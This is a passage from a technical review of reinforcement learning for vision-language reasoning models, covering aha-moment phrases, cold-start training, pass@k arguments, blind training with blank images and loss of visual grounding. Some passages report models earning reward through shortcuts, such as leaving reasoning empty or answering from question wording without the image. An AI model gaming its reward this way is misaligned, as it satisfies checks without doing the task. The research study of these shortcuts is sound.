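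Meng and colleagues' results count against Zhou and colleagues' claim that starting without supervised training is the key to a true aha moment. The instruct version of Meng and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model also wrote longer responses as its reward rose, and in some of them it returned to the image with phrases such as "Upon closer inspection". In one case its result disagreed with what it had read from the picture, so it looked again and reached the right answer. But when they added a drift penalty of 0.01, responses from the same starting model kept getting shorter. So whether responses get longer depends on the training settings as well as the starting model.

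### Do "aha" phrases go with correct answers?

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) mainly studies training on worked examples first, but it also directly compares the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with two models that other teams made from it by reinforcement learning, VLAA-Thinker and MM-Eureka. Each model answered every MathVision question 16 times, and the responses were searched for words such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check".

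These words already appeared in responses before reinforcement learning. Their frequency (apparently the percentage of responses containing them) was 6.07 for Qwen2.5-VL, 6.59 for VLAA-Thinker and 11.98 for MM-Eureka. Accuracy in those responses fell from 20.17% for Qwen2.5-VL to 18.98% for VLAA-Thinker and 18.68% for MM-Eureka, while overall accuracy on MathVision rose from 24.9% to 26.6% and 28.4%, respectively. The paper concludes that the aha moment may be "more of a mirage" than a sign of better reasoning.

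The numbers show that counting such phrases is a poor way to measure progress, but not that rechecking is useless. A model probably rechecks more often on hard questions, where it would have done badly anyway. A fairer test would compare responses to the same question with and without a recheck, or cut a response off just before the recheck and see what the model would have answered.

Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, followed the same quantities throughout training. They trained instruct versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on each of two sets of mathematics problems, with three runs each, and tracked 15 words associated with rechecking. Responses with more of these words were longer. But in two of the four combinations of model and problem set, accuracy rose while length fell, and length also varied between runs that differed only in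 random seed.

In the combination where rechecking became more common, responses that contained it stayed between 20% and 30% accurate. Most of the overall improvement came from responses without rechecking words. Ma and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies a behavior the models already have. They suspect the behavior came from pretraining, because Qwen2.5-VL showed more of it than Qwen2-VL throughout.

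Both studies used instruct models, so their results don't rule out that the Qwen2-VL base model learned to write "But wait!" during training. To find out, researchers would have to sample that base model many times before training and search the outputs for similar phrases, preferably after finding a way to stop it from writing HTML.

### The same recipe with sound and video

A more direct way to test written reasoning is to train one model to reason before answering and another to answer straight away. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for audio in *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used an instruct model, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, but otherwise closely followed Zhou and colleagues' method, using GRPO, eight responses per question and the same drift penalty. They trained on roughly 38,000 questions about everyday recordings, such as what event a clickety-clack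 sound belongs to.

On 1,000 test questions about sounds, music and speech, the untrained model scored 49.2%. The model trained to reason in writing scored 61.1%, and the one trained to give only an answer scored 64.5% and led in all three categories. A gap of 34 questions between single runs is too small to prove that reasoning hurt accuracy, and the 512-token limit may have lowered the reasoning model's score. Still, most of the gain didn't need written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues likewise report that their instruct model did better when they prompted it for the answer alone.

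*SARI* (2025) used the same audio model and also found a large gain from GRPO, but explicit reasoning worked better after a supervised warm-up.

The results for video are mixed. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) applied reinforcement learning with written reasoning directly to Qwen2.5-VL. The gains varied widely across three tests, with scores rising from 66.0 to 66.1, from 67.1 to 71.2 and from 54.7 to 56.4. *Video-R1* (2025) reports aha moments in video reasoning, but its model had first trained on 165,000 worked examples, which could have taught it to write that way.

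With small models, reasoning can disappear. In *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), direct reinforcement learning without a length reward sometimes produced a model that left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. Such responses satisfied the required format and could still earn the full reward. The same thing happened with the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. A cold start with 16 human-written examples stopped it. *VisualThinker*, the later conference version of Zhou and colleagues' work, also adds a small amount of cold-start data and reports 70.58% on CV-Bench, up from 59.47%.

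## Worked examples first, and whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

A cold start avoids such failures by training the model on full solutions before any reward arrives. For each question there is already a worked solution $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t\mid v,x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

which makes every token of that solution more likely. In GRPO's terms, this is like giving every solution the same positive advantage and having no wrong responses to move away from. The more important difference is where the solutions come from. GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model itself sampled, so a question it always fails teaches it nothing. A cold start can train it on a solution that it would practically never have written.

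The solutions usually come from a larger model, called the teacher. Researchers have the teacher answer each question, often several times, and keep the solutions whose final answer matches the reference answer. This method, called rejection sampling, needs an answer key, as reinforcement learning does, and it also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

### Each stage on its own

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* contains the cleanest comparison. The researchers took 50,000 questions from 13 open datasets covering geometry, charts and school science, and had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL write the solutions. They then trained the two smaller Qwen2.5-VL models in three ways: on the solutions alone, with GRPO alone on the same questions, and on the solutions followed by GRPO. The scores are averages over MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista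 and WeMath.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 49.47 |
| Cold start only | 49.46 | 53.62 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.79 | 55.10 |
| Both | 50.84 | 55.66 |

Using both stages gives the best score at each size, but reinforcement learning adds much less after a cold start than on its own. At three billion parameters it adds 1.4 points instead of 8.8, and at seven billion it adds 2.0 instead of 5.6. At seven billion parameters, the cold start adds only 0.56 points over reinforcement learning alone, all of it from WeMath. The combined run also trained for longer, since it went through the questions in two stages. The case for a cold start is stronger at three billion parameters, where it adds two points.

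The researchers also varied the worked solutions for the smaller model.

| Worked solutions | After cold start | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 48.79 |
| From the 32B teacher | 49.46 | 50.84 |
| From a 7B teacher | 47.45 | 50.01 |
| Image description, then solution | 46.31 | 48.94 |
| Wrong attempt, then correct one | 47.39 | 48.72 |
| Draft, self-criticism, final answer | 45.87 | 49.54 |
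| Right and wrong answers mixed | 48.38 | 50.00 |
| Only wrong answers | 45.22 | 48.26 |

The last row is surprising because training on solutions that all end in a wrong answer still raised the score by five points. The researchers conclude that a model can learn the structure of a worked solution whether or not the solution is correct. That seems right, although a solution with a wrong ending can contain many correct steps, and some of the five points may come from clearer answers. After reinforcement learning, most of the differences between the rows shrink, and two of the cold starts score slightly lower than no cold start.

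### A much larger cold start

*OpenMMReasoner* describes training the seven-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen2.5-VL with a cold start on 874,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on 74,000 questions. The model's average over 12 test scores rose from 42.7 to 49.4 after the cold start and to 54.3 after reinforcement learning.

| Test set | Before | After cold start | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
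| MathVista | 69.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| MathVerse | 41.1 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| MathVision | 25.5 | 36.6 | 43.6 |
| WeMath | 53.1 | 67.2 | 79.0 |
| LogicVista | 47.9 | 46.2 | 50.0 |

The set began as about 103,000 questions, which a teacher model with 235 billion parameters answered. With one verified solution per question, the average score over MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision rose from 45.3 to 50.5. With up to eight different solutions per question, it reached 55.2. Filtering the examples by difficulty lowered it to 51.3, which the researchers attributed to the loss of variety.

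The reinforcement learning runs in this comparison all start from a cold-started model, so they don't show what the reward alone would have achieved. But the cold start by itself beats several models that other teams trained by reinforcement learning without one. VL-Rethinker, for example, scores 73.7 on MathVista, 46.4 on MathVerse and 28.4 on MathVision in the same table. A teacher this strong probably helps more than a few tens of thousands of questions with answers.

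A model's score after the cold start is a poor predictor of its gain from reinforcement learning. Two of the cold-started models had almost the same average, 49.2 and 49.4, but only one had extra mathematics in its examples. Reinforcement learning with GSPO raised the first to 51.0 and the second to 54.3. (GSPO resembles GRPO but computes one probability ratio per response instead of one per token.) With a different method and only eight responses per question, the second model fell to 45.6.

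### When imitation makes a model worse

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, found the opposite effect. They trained the seven-billion-parameter base and instruct versions of Qwen2-VL with GRPO, either directly or after supervised training on 25,000 worked examples, and averaged the scores over six mathematics and logic tests. The base model reached 30.7 with GRPO alone and 25.7 with the worked examples first. The instruct model scored 28.8 before this training, 32.5 after GRPO alone, and 19.8 after both stages, nine points below its starting score.

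Chen and colleagues attribute this to "pseudo reasoning paths". They think the model learns to imitate an expert's hesitations and long detours, and that this habit then limits what it explores. Their training curves fit that account. A three-billion-parameter model first trained on 10,000 worked examples began reinforcement learning with a reward of about 0.20 and ended near 0.35. Without those examples, it began near 0.05 and ended near 0.5.

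However, most of the damage may have come from these particular examples. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, reads only text, so GPT-4o described each image in words for it to reason from. A third model then removed phrases that revealed this, such as references to a "caption". The student therefore learned to imitate a model that reasoned about images without access to them. Supervised training alone, before any reinforcement learning, lowered the score of the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 31.8 to 21.6 with 25,000 examples and to 12.7 with 126,000. The 25,000 were the ones that small Qwen models predicted least well, so they were also far from how the student would naturally write.

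By contrast, the teacher in *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* could see the images and belonged to the same model family as its students. This seems the most likely reason the results differ, but neither study tested it by giving both kinds of teacher the same questions. The untrained three-billion-parameter model also scores 56.3 on MathVista in one study and 61.2 in the other, so differences in testing may explain part of the difference in results.

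*VisionThink* (2025) suggests another cause, based on a smaller experiment that tried cold starts of 2,000 and 8,000 examples on Qwen2.5-VL. Both versions improved with reinforcement learning but still scored below the model that had skipped the cold start. The paper's explanation is that the instruct model had already been through supervised training on far more varied data, and the narrow set of new examples overwrote some of what it had learned. This would also explain why the instruct model lost more than the base model in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

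Wang and colleagues showed with VL-Rethinker that a model can do well without a teacher. Their seven-billion-parameter model improved from 68.2 to 74.9 on MathVista and from 25.1 to 32.3 on MathVision. They did not test a cold start, though their work is sometimes counted as evidence against imitation, and the model did learn partly from worked examples, which it wrote itself. The researchers appended a prompt such as "Wait, does it seem right?" to some responses and let the model continue. They kept the continuations that ended in a correct answer and trained on them with a supervised loss alongside the reward. Without this step, the model scored 72.4 on MathVista and 29.8 on MathVision.

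### What developers do

Qwen3-VL's training relies heavily on worked examples. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes removing cold-start solutions that ended in wrong answers, repeated themselves or appeared to guess without enough reasoning. The smaller models then learn from a stronger one, first by imitating its responses. Next they write their own responses, and training moves their probability for each token toward the stronger model's. Like GRPO, this second method trains a model on text it wrote itself, but it provides information at every token instead of one reward at the end. Reinforcement learning comes last and covers mathematics, reading text in images, locating objects and following instructions.

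DeepSeek also went back to a cold start for its released model, and the GLM developers recommend one. Pure zero-RL has mostly remained a research method, used in models such as VisualThinker-R1-Zero. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) notes that open work on visual reasoning usually starts from instruct models because training from a base model is unstable and less effective. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the instruct model likewise finished 1.8 points ahead of the base model when both were trained with GRPO alone.

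Some newer recipes mix the two kinds of training. *Beacon* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a cold start and then reinforcement learning, sampling eight responses per question. GRPO gets no training signal when all eight are wrong, so an expert model then makes up to three attempts at the question, and its work becomes a structured hint for the student. If the expert also fails, *Beacon* drops the question.

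There is decent evidence that worked examples without images help prepare a model for visual reasoning. The Qwen team used only text when its smaller models learned from the stronger one, and reports significant gains on multimodal tasks as well. In *OpenMMReasoner*, adding text-only mathematics to the cold start raised the average score from 55.2 to 55.6. Adding mathematics with images raised it by the same amount, and adding both raised it to 56.3. The ReVisual-R1 models, from *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), had a cold start of about 283,000 examples, all text-only, and first saw images in the reinforcement learning stage.

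Training on text can teach a model to set out a proof, but presumably not to find the equal sides in a diagram. The Qwen team trained this visual skill separately, with a million examples of pointing at things like corners and intersections and two million questions about what diagrams show. All the models above could read images before their text-only training began.

### More reliable, or more able?

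If reinforcement learning works only with responses that the model already produces, it might never teach the model to solve anything new. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. (Their paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.) To estimate it for one question, they sampled $n$ responses, counted the $c$ correct ones and computed

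$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ responses that contain no correct response. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, the measure shows roughly which questions the model can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in different directions. Suppose a model solves the two questions on a test with probabilities 20% and 5% on each attempt. Pass@1 is the average, 12.5%. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{64}$, which is almost exactly 100% for the first question and 96.2% for the second, so pass@64 is 98.1%. If training raises the first probability to 90% and leaves the second unchanged, pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but pass@64 stays at 98.1% because the model could already solve the first question within 64 attempts. If training also lowers the second probability to 0.5%, pass@1 still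 rises, to 45.3%, but pass@64 falls to 63.7%.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this last pattern. They trained the text-only Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO and tested it on 821 Omni-MATH competition problems that they had kept out of training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy nearly tripled, but the number of problems the model could solve at all fell by about 43. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained by another team solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

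For the visual experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K and tested it on MathVista and MathVision. They removed the multiple-choice questions, since 64 guesses among four options will almost always include the right one. The curves had the same shape as for text: the trained model was ahead for small $k$, but the original model solved more of the questions when $k$ was large. They also read the responses to some of the hardest problems, with accuracy below 5%. For each model, seven out of eight problems had at least one correct answer reached by sound reasoning, so luck doesn't explain the original model's successes. Eight problems is a small sample, though, and the original model was an instruct model already trained on many worked solutions.

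The result fits what Meng and colleagues saw in MM-Eureka, where training hardly changed the number of questions with no correct response. By contrast, when Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, it beat its base model at every $k$. Learning from a good teacher model can extend what a model is able to solve, which their reinforcement learning runs did not do.

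### Objections to the pass@k argument

Base models did not overtake trained ones everywhere, although that is the headline conclusion. After 150 steps, pass@256 fell by less than a point on Omni-MATH and rose from 96.2 to 97.2 on MATH500, an easier set. A model trained with a different algorithm, Reinforce++, ended slightly above the base model on all three sets of problems. The clear losses came with longer training on the same 2,000 questions, so they may be partly due to too much repetition. Sampling 32 responses per question during training instead of eight reduced the loss at large $k$.

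Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities also depends on what counts as an ability. Someone who asks a model to solve a problem sees one answer, and can't pick the correct one out of 256 without a way to check them. For that person, a rise from 5% to 90% correct is effectively a new ability. Pass@k measures something narrower, which is whether the model ever produced a solution before training. This matters for the method's limits because, if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, its gains will stop once the model reliably solves the problems it could sometimes solve before.

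Yue and colleagues think this happens because the space of possible texts is so large. A program learning Go can find good moves by chance, while a language model that departs far from its pretraining mostly writes nonsense and gets no reward. They leave open whether much more training would overcome this limit.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that this limit applies to standard training, where the hardest questions yield no correct response to reinforce. As its title indicates, it disputes that the limit applies to reinforcement learning in general, and it proposes overcoming it with a curriculum, a planned progression of training questions. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) cites *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* and another work whose title claims that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". The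 subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests a position in between.

Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more by acting in an environment over several turns, and recent work has reported large gains there. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), GRPO raised a multimodal model's success rate from 13.47% to 80.35% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and from 1.56% to 81.25% in another environment, EzPoints. A rate of 1.56% is one success in 64, so the model could already do EzPoints occasionally before this training, and even that gain doesn't prove it learned a new ability. If every attempt had that chance, the model's pass@64 before training would be about 63%.

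## Whether the model learns from the images

As with the triangle problem, a model can reach a correct answer by reading the image carefully, taking a shortcut or guessing, and GRPO rewards all three equally. The model's score on questions with images can therefore rise even if it learned little from the images.

Researchers use blind training to check whether a model learns from the images. They replace the images with blank ones during training, keep the questions, answers, reward and number of steps the same, and then test the model with real images. If it improves about as much as a normally trained model, the training images contributed little.

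Removing the images at test time, rather than during training, measures whether the trained model uses them. A model trained without images may get better at answering questions that come with images, yet still fail when those images are removed.

### Half of the gain without any diagrams

Ye and colleagues did both experiments in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained the three-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen2.5-VL for 100 steps on 1,288 Geometry3K problems. Depending on the training run, each problem came with its real diagram, a caption describing the diagram, no image, or a plain gray rectangle. Each model then answered 601 test problems, once with the diagrams and once with gray rectangles. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

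| Trained with | Diagrams at test | Gray at test | Share of normal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.5 | 9.0 | – |
| Real diagrams | 41.3 | 10.9 | 100% |
| Captions | 34.6 | 11.4 | 72% |
| No image | 31.2 | 10.5 | 57% |
| Gray rectangle | 30.0 | 10.4 | 52% |

The gray-trained model saw no diagrams during reinforcement learning but still made about half of the normal gain. When tested without diagrams, though, it barely beats the untrained model. It probably got better at choosing a theorem, doing the algebra and stating the answer, and combined these skills with its existing ability to read diagrams.

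Some of the improvement comes from giving readable answers more often. The untrained model gave no readable answer to 104 of the 601 problems, and by a rough calculation those problems account for about 30% of the normal gain. On the other 497, gray training still recovered 51% of the normal gain.

Blind training can work only because some blind answers are right. If every attempt had a 9% chance of success, about 38% of groups of five responses would contain both right and wrong answers. The true figure is probably lower, since some problems are much easier to guess than others, but it's enough for the model to learn through GRPO.

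The seven-billion-parameter model solved 141 of the 601 problems before training, 290 after normal training and 257 after gray training. Gray training thus produced 78% of the gain from normal training, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%. This comparison used one run per condition.

### Wrong images and missing questions

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried more ways of corrupting the Geometry3K training data. Besides blanking the images, they paired questions with random images from the set, or kept the right image and removed the question's text. The scores are averages over MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and WeMath.

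| Training data | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Normal | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Question text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

Blank images recover 50% of the gain at three billion parameters and 86% at seven billion, close to the figures from Ye and colleagues. The paper emphasizes that random images outperform the correct ones at seven billion.

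That lead is only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. At three billion parameters, scores with the correct images were more than two points higher than with any spoiled version, so the correct images did contribute something.

Training with blank images also worked with other problem sets. When trained on 7,000 mixed visual mathematics problems, the smaller model gained 8.5 points with real images and 7.1 with blank ones. When trained on CLEVR's scenes of simple shapes, it gained 3.5 points with real images and 2.5 with blank ones. But the tests were all mathematical, so they would probably not have shown any improvement in reading scenes.

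Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from blind training because they reach the right answer more often without the image. On Geometry3K with blank images, the larger model started at 9.7% and the smaller one at 7.6%. The larger model may also have had less to learn about reading diagrams. Neither explanation predicts how the pattern continues in much larger models, and the largest model in these experiments has seven billion parameters.

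The trained models did use images at test time. Blanking the images cut the normally trained larger model's average score from 53.5 to 30.7. Its score fell only from 59.8 to 52.3 on the MathVerse problems that put the most information in words, but from 47.5 to 24.5 on those that put most of the information in the diagram.

By contrast, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking with Deltas* that their GRPO-trained seven-billion-parameter model averaged 62.0 over six tests with images and 58.3 without them, which they take as evidence that it had become a "blind reasoner". This is hard to accept, because their untrained model fell from 42.9 to 27.5 when they masked only parts of each image. They also report 34.1% on Geometry3K without images, while the comparable model from Ye and colleagues got 12.5% with gray rectangles. The numbers look much more like the results of removing images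 during training than during testing.

### One physics problem in four versions

If training improved the use of images, it should help more on questions that put more of their information in the image. *SEEPHYS PRO* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions with the same physics and the same answer. The first version describes everything in words. The second moves the structure, such as the layout of a circuit, into a picture. The third also moves the labels and values into the picture, and the fourth puts the whole problem, including a handwritten question, into one image.

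Across 15 models, average accuracy fell from 49.2% on the first version to 46.1%, 38.7% and 35.8% on the other three. The largest drop came when the values moved into the picture, where a model has to work out which number belongs to which part. On a subset of 200 problems, 100 Chinese high-school students scored 54.0% on the text version and 56.0% on the all-image version.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 other physics problems that GPT-5-mini had judged to require their images. Blind training used the same problems with the images replaced by black ones.

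| Training | Text version | All-image version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Normal | 18.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Blind | 20.9 | 13.0 | 7.9 |

Blind training scored higher than normal training even on the version where the model has to read everything from an image. Neither kind of training closed the gap between the all-image and text scores. The gap widened in points, but this overstates the change because such a gap tends to grow when both scores rise. The all-image score was 65% of the text score before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training, so the fraction of successes the model lost when it had to read everything from an image stayed roughly the same.

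Blind training replaces each image with a black one but keeps the question text, so Xiang and colleagues tested deleting the text as well. Blind training still raised Qwen3-VL-4B's MathVerse score by about 26.6 points at its peak when a quarter of the training text was deleted, but the gain was nearly zero when all of it was. On MMK12, the gain fell from about 19 points to less than one. This is good evidence that the model learns from the wording of the questions during blind training, and that reinforcement learning on arbitrary inputs would not have produced the same gains.

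No single part of the wording accounts for the gains. Answer options were an obvious source of shortcuts in mathematics, but in physics the gains usually remained after one kind of text, such as formulas or numbers, was deleted. Even when a problem is impossible to solve without its picture, a model can still learn from thousands of similar problems which formulas usually apply and what answers usually look like.

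Real images did help in some of these experiments. Normal training was clearly better for Qwen3-VL-4B on OlympiadBench and on PhyX, another physics test. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B had mostly learned the answer format, it gained another 9.6 points on MathVerse with real images and 3.9 with black ones. On MMK12, the corresponding gains were 21.2 and 19.1, so the choice of test makes a large difference. (Many of these comparisons use the highest score reached during training, which favours lucky checkpoints.)

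### How much a test depends on its images

Comparing accuracy with and without images can mislead, because guessing earns points either way. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy expected from chance, $c$:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}.$$

On BLINK, a test of visual perception, their untrained three-billion-parameter model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without. Chance alone gives 37.7%, so without images the model kept only about 27% of its accuracy above chance. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse it kept 66%, so much of what a model needs for that test is evidently in the text. Without the correction for chance, the two figures are almost the same, 83% for BLINK and 85% for MathVerse.

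Models can also answer some training questions without the images. On the free-form part of ViRL39K, a widely used training set, Google's Gemma-3 scored 43.0% with images and 31.2% without them. InternVL3-9B fell from 26.9% to 13.0%. Neither is a Qwen model, so the weakness in the questions isn't limited to one family, although nearly all the blind training used Qwen models.

### Same question, different picture

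Ye and colleagues also made tests that nobody can pass without looking at the pictures. One pair of pictures shows eight labelled points on a coordinate grid, with the question "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In the first picture, the lowest point is K8 at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second, only K8 has moved, to (6, −1), so the answer is 6. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer twice, so it can't get both right.

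The question can reveal more or less about the target. An arrow can mark K8, so the model only has to read its coordinate. The question can name K8 without the arrow, so the model has to find the label first. Or it can give only the description "smallest y-coordinate", so the model must also work out which point fits. Ye and colleagues call this last task discovery.

They gave pairs with marked or named points to the three-billion-parameter models trained on Geometry3K, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were. On marked points, accuracy started at 32.0% and rose by 14.3 points after training with real diagrams and by 13.8 after training with gray rectangles. On named points, accuracy started at 45.5%. It rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and fell by 2.8 with gray rectangles. Ordinary geometry training made the models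 better at reading a value that was marked for them, and they improved almost as much without real diagrams.

The larger model learned a little from the diagrams. Its accuracy on named points rose by 3.5 percentage points after training on real images. It rose by 1.2 percentage points after training on gray images, which could easily be noise.

Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*. For 926 geometry problems, they asked models separate questions about individual facts in each diagram, such as which angle measures 50°, and also gave them the same problems entirely in words. In the models of seven to nine billion parameters that they studied, reinforcement learning mainly improved the reading of diagrams and made answers more consistent when a diagram was rotated or relabelled. The effect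 was larger after a strong cold start on text, and modest without one.

The two findings are compatible. Chung and colleagues compared finished models and had no blind-trained versions, so they measured whether models got better at reading diagrams, but not what caused any improvement. The marked-point results show that such an improvement can come from training without diagrams.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found that the gains from reinforcement learning depended on changes in the models' middle and later layers. They concluded that it improves the connection between vision and reasoning more than it improves perception in general.

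### When visual grounding gets worse

Visual grounding, the ability to find and read the relevant parts of an image, can also decline during training. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model twice on Geometry3K, for 400 steps each time, using real diagrams throughout. "Named points" is again the share of pairs with both answers correct.

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Named points, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Named points, run 2 |
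|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 44.7 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |

The geometry score was well above the untrained model's at every checkpoint, but the ability to find a named point ended below where it started, a loss that the geometry score alone would not reveal. Between steps 100 and 200 the two moved in opposite directions. After that both fell, so some of the later loss may be general damage from training too long on a small set. These runs also differed from the 100-step runs in their selection of problems, their reward, and in allowing the image encoder to change, so they show that the loss can happen but don't establish its cause.

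The gray-trained models lost some grounding, and the losses were strangely similar across runs. Each of the three runs failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. When all three runs got the same picture wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 39 times out of 40. The most common error was answering 1 when the correct coordinate was −1. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes. Perhaps geometry training, where lengths and angles are positive, discourages negative answers, though that would explain only some of the errors.

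*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that other teams' reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL also generally scored below the original models on tests of perception and robustness. When Phan and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model on reasoning rewards alone, its score on a perception task dropped by 7%. Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B-RL mostly kept its general abilities, which Phan and colleagues attribute to training on a mixture of tasks beyond mathematics. They likewise prevented the loss in their own model by mixing general data back into training.

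Relying less on the image would be more serious in medicine, but the evidence that this happens there is weaker. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with a version that another team trained further by reinforcement learning on medical images and questions. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, while the share of answers that changed when the image was replaced with a wrong one fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The accuracy gain is only nine questions out of 400. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, since "Is the liver normal?" can have the same correct answer for two different scans.

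### Making the image necessary

Some researchers respond to these problems by changing the reward, but Ye and colleagues kept the reward and changed the training questions. They argue that the model should need the image to answer each question correctly (visual necessity) and should succeed on some attempts but not all (learnability).

Before training, one can measure both how much the image helps with a question and whether the model can learn from that question. The seven-billion-parameter model answered each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without. If $b$ is its success rate with the image and $q$ its success rate without, then $b-q$ measures how much the image helps. The model can learn from a question only if $0<b<1$, because GRPO needs both right and wrong answers to compare.

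They generated 2,880 training questions about scenes like the one with K8, each with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate of a point described only by its position relative to the others, and half asked for the label of such a point. In some pairs the target moved, in some a different point became the target, and in some the picture changed but the answer stayed the same. About 93% of the questions met both conditions. Without the images, the model answered correctly in only 133 of 46,080 attempts.

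The test used new scenes with 20 points, more than any training scene had. Discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. In these scenes, accuracy also rose from about 61% to 89% on marked points and from 62% to 95% on named points, although the model had never trained on those questions.

After 30 steps of training on gray rectangles instead of real images, the model scored 38.5% with real test images, slightly below where it began. Over four repetitions, training on real images produced scores 35 points higher on average than training on gray rectangles. The result differs from Geometry3K mostly because lucky guesses were rarer here. With a success rate of 0.3%, only about 1.5% of groups of five answers contain a correct one, so blind training had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

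A further experiment rules out that explanation. Ye and colleagues kept the real images but added a written description of each scene to the prompt, so the model could often answer from the text. By step 30, it was answering 97% to 99% of its training questions correctly, about as many as the normal model. But its discovery accuracy from the image alone had risen by only 12 points, compared with 32 for models trained without the descriptions. The model had the images and earned rewards about as often, but the descriptions gave it an easier way to earn them. I think this is the strongest result in the paper.

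 It also can't come from better eyesight in any literal sense, since the image encoder stayed frozen and only the language model changed.

A task that requires the image is of little use if the model can't learn it. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-VL models with GRPO on a spatial reasoning task they could hardly do from plain images. Accuracy went from 1.4% to 0.8% for the four-billion-parameter model and from 0.2% to 0.4% for the eight-billion-parameter one. When the researchers added text symbols to the images, the same training raised accuracy from 1.4% to 5.2% for the smaller model and from 1.2% to 5.8% for the larger. With the symbols, the models presumably gave enough correct answers for training to get started, though accuracy remained very low.

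After 30 steps of training only on constructed scenes, the seven-billion-parameter model from Ye and colleagues had fallen from 50.9% to 41.9% on ordinary ViRL39K questions, mostly because it did worse on multiple choice. With a mixture that was one third constructed scenes, the model scored 51.9% and still gained 27.5 points on discovery, compared with 33 for constructed scenes alone. Training on ordinary questions alone raised the ViRL39K score to 54.8% but did not change discovery.

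The new skill also seems fairly narrow. It carried over to a separate set of coordinate plots, where accuracy on pairs with named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Scores on tables and on another style of marked plot changed by at most about five points. Photographs are harder to use because a short program can't move one object and recompute the answer. Ye and colleagues leave them for later work, which would first have to measure how much each question depends on its photograph.

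## Rewards that check more than the final answer

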